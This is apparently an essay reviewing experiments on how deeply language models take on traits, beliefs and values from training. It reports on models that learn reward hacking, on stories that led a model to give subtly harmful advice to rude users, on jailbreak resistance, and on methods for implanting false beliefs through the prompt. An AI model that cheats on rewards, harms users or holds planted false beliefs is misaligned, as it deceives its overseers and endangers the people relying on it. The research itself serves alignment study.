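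A control experiment shows that documents can change how a model generalizes. The researchers wrote about 19,000 documents saying that reward hackers prefer to judge actions by their consequences, a link that the original model didn't make. After learning to cheat, a model trained on these documents judged actions by their consequences significantly more often than the original model, the document-trained model before it learned to cheat, or a model that learned to cheat without the documents. Jose and Stastny conclude that document training at this scale can form a new association but does not easily override an old one, such as the link between cheating and malice that the model presumably learned in pretraining.

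Jose and Stastny's title implies that the approving attitude was shallow. That inference assumes that a model which really approved of reward hacking would have been protected, which may not hold, since a person can sincerely think it acceptable to lie to an enemy, spend years doing it, and become less honest with friends. The inoculation prompt also did more than express approval. One version told the model that its only goal was to pass the tests, which made cheating a form of obedience, whereas the documents only made it permissible. Jose and Stastny suggest that the documents may instead have strengthened the model's link between reward hacking and misalignment, and that this outweighed any protective effect.

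Under any of these interpretations, a tester who relied on the questioning would have made a wrong prediction. The finding comes from one model and one training environment, and the documents were few compared with the text used in pretraining. Jose and Stastny cite a similar result from OpenAI researchers, who trained models on documents about good AI behaviour. Alignment scores rose in settings similar to those in the documents, but the gains often disappeared in more realistic settings or after further training.

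### Traits from stories and from early training

Training on stories tests whether a model can pick up a trait that nobody has described as its own. In *Story Imprinting*, researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories in which one human character advises another. In 100 of them, the person asking for advice became insulting, and the adviser responded with friendly but subtly harmful suggestions. After training, the model gave harmful advice in 16 per cent of ordinary conversations in which the user turned rude, and in none where the user stayed polite. The rate with rude users was 0.3 per cent without this training and 0.9 per cent after training on harmless stories only. The test conversations covered subjects that the stories' scenarios did not, such as medicine and home wiring, so the model had learned to give harmful advice in response to rudeness, rather than to repeat particular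 sentences.

A second experiment conveyed preferences only through body language. Characters gave good advice about spreadsheets while their fingers paused or their posture stiffened. A model trained on these stories became less likely to choose a spreadsheet task over a request for emotional support. This is evidence that the model inferred an attitude and adopted it, but the test measured only which task the model said it would choose, not whether it did spreadsheet work less well.

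The model took on more from characters who resembled it. When polite, helpful characters talked about bees after being told not to do something, and dismissive ones talked about crows, the Assistant tended to bring up bees. Under a prompt that made the model dismissive, it more often brought up crows. The researchers say that the influence of purely human characters may conflict with the persona selection model. Marks and colleagues do expect the Assistant to draw on human characters, but they also ask what sort of character would produce a given output. Here the output was a story, and a person who writes about a spiteful adviser is not usually spiteful. On that reasoning, the training should have produced a storyteller, but the Assistant acquired the adviser's habit.

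Minder and colleagues tested whether it matters when in training a model is exposed to such material. They trained models from scratch, the larger with 3 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens. They added short first-person reflections on the text, written to follow a list of values, to about a tenth of the documents. One model was trained on the reflections throughout pretraining and another on the same reflections only at the end. They then post-trained both models in the same way.

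The model with early reflections was better at choosing responses that complied with the listed values. It also made fewer risky choices in moral dilemmas that the training had never covered, such as whether an AI should report fabricated results in the trial of a life-saving drug. It ranked truthfulness and justice highest among 16 values, while the model with late reflections ranked learning and creativity highest, as models without reflections did. The model with late reflections also chose no better in the dilemmas than models without reflections. The gap in risky choices between early and late reflections was about 4 percentage points for a smaller pair of models and 19 for the larger pair.

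But late reflections were enough to make a model resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get harmful answers, and the late model resisted them better than the early one. A developer who checked only jailbreaks would have found the late training entirely successful. The dilemmas measured only choices between descriptions of actions, because the researchers inferred the models' preferences from the probabilities of two fixed options. Much of the benefit of early training also disappeared when the post-training examples didn't express the same persona.

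A questionnaire alone can't show that further pretraining has changed a model's character. In *Experiences Build Characters*, Wang, Zhuang and Liu (2026) continued the pretraining of Llama 3 8B on eleven equal-sized selections of text, such as legal or biomedical writing. They gave the resulting models a Big Five questionnaire and concluded that experience builds character. But these models also scored lower than the original on most subjects in two standard knowledge tests, so the changes in their questionnaire answers might reflect new wording habits or a general loss of ability as easily as a new disposition.

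### Beliefs that last only as long as the prompt

In Slocum and colleagues' experiments, prompted beliefs collapsed under pressure, but training can make them more robust. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on documents about thousands of false claims, always placing the relevant claim in a marked part of the prompt. They wanted the model to treat any claim placed there as something it knew. They counted a success only if the model acted on the claim and never mentioned the prompt as its source.

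On simple questions about claims not used in training, the success rate was 0.09 for the original model, 0.65 after training on 100 claims and 0.86 after training on 10,000. The trained model also used the claims in causal questions and rough estimates almost as often as models trained on documents about one claim each. But when a user said that authoritative sources disagreed, it abandoned the claims more often than those models did.

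The low starting figure is hard to interpret. When the original model went along with a claim, it almost always cited the source, and Sutradhar and Roger scored this as a failure. But a person who says "according to the briefing" may still believe the briefing, so the score depends on both whether the model believes the claim and whether it leaves out the source. They made this problem worse by training the model further with a reward for using the claim without citing the prompt. They acknowledge that training against their own measure makes the measure harder to trust.

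For this reason, the researchers also looked inside the model, using a method that translates its activations into the words they point towards. When the original model processed a false claim, words such as "false" and "wrong" came up often. In the trained model, they came up about as rarely as they did for true facts. This is useful evidence because the researchers had not trained the model directly on this measure, but the absence of a few words is only a rough sign of belief.

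Claims about events after the training data were the easiest to implant by document training but among the hardest to implant through the prompt. The model had not seen these events in training, so it correctly identified the prompt as its source. Document training on a single false claim also made models worse at telling real things from invented ones such as Hogwarts, while the model that read its claims from the prompt kept most of this ability. Some of the apparent depth of document-trained beliefs may therefore come from a greater general tendency to accept claims as true.

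### Depth as a matter of degree

The experiments support treating a trait's depth as a matter of degree, but not measuring it on a single scale. A belief that depends on the prompt can affect estimates on distantly related questions and still disappear in the next conversation. Late training on values can protect a model against jailbreaks without changing its choices in dilemmas. The model applied the gravity claim even to the search for planets, but abandoned it when it had to criticize the claim. Because these results support different predictions, calling a trait "deep" is of little use without saying which tests it passed.

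Ordinary questions tend to elicit what a model was trained to produce. The tests that exposed shallow traits gave models a different task. Asking a model to find errors in a text showed that its belief in the gravity claim was shallow. Sustained argument exposed prompted beliefs in the same way, and unfamiliar dilemmas exposed values added late in pretraining. Jose and Stastny's approving model withstood both criticism and argument, and only further training showed that its attitude didn't control what it learned next.

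A test of trained caution could follow the same plan. Researchers would train one model on documents that describe it as careful, and another by rewarding it for careful work on many tasks. After checking that both answered questions and handled files with equal care, they would reward each for rushing through one narrow kind of task, such as formatting tables. If only the first model then began deleting files without asking, its caution would have been shallower than the second's, even though both had done equally well on every earlier test. Running this experiment requires the ability to train copies of a model, which most outside testers of commercial systems don't have.
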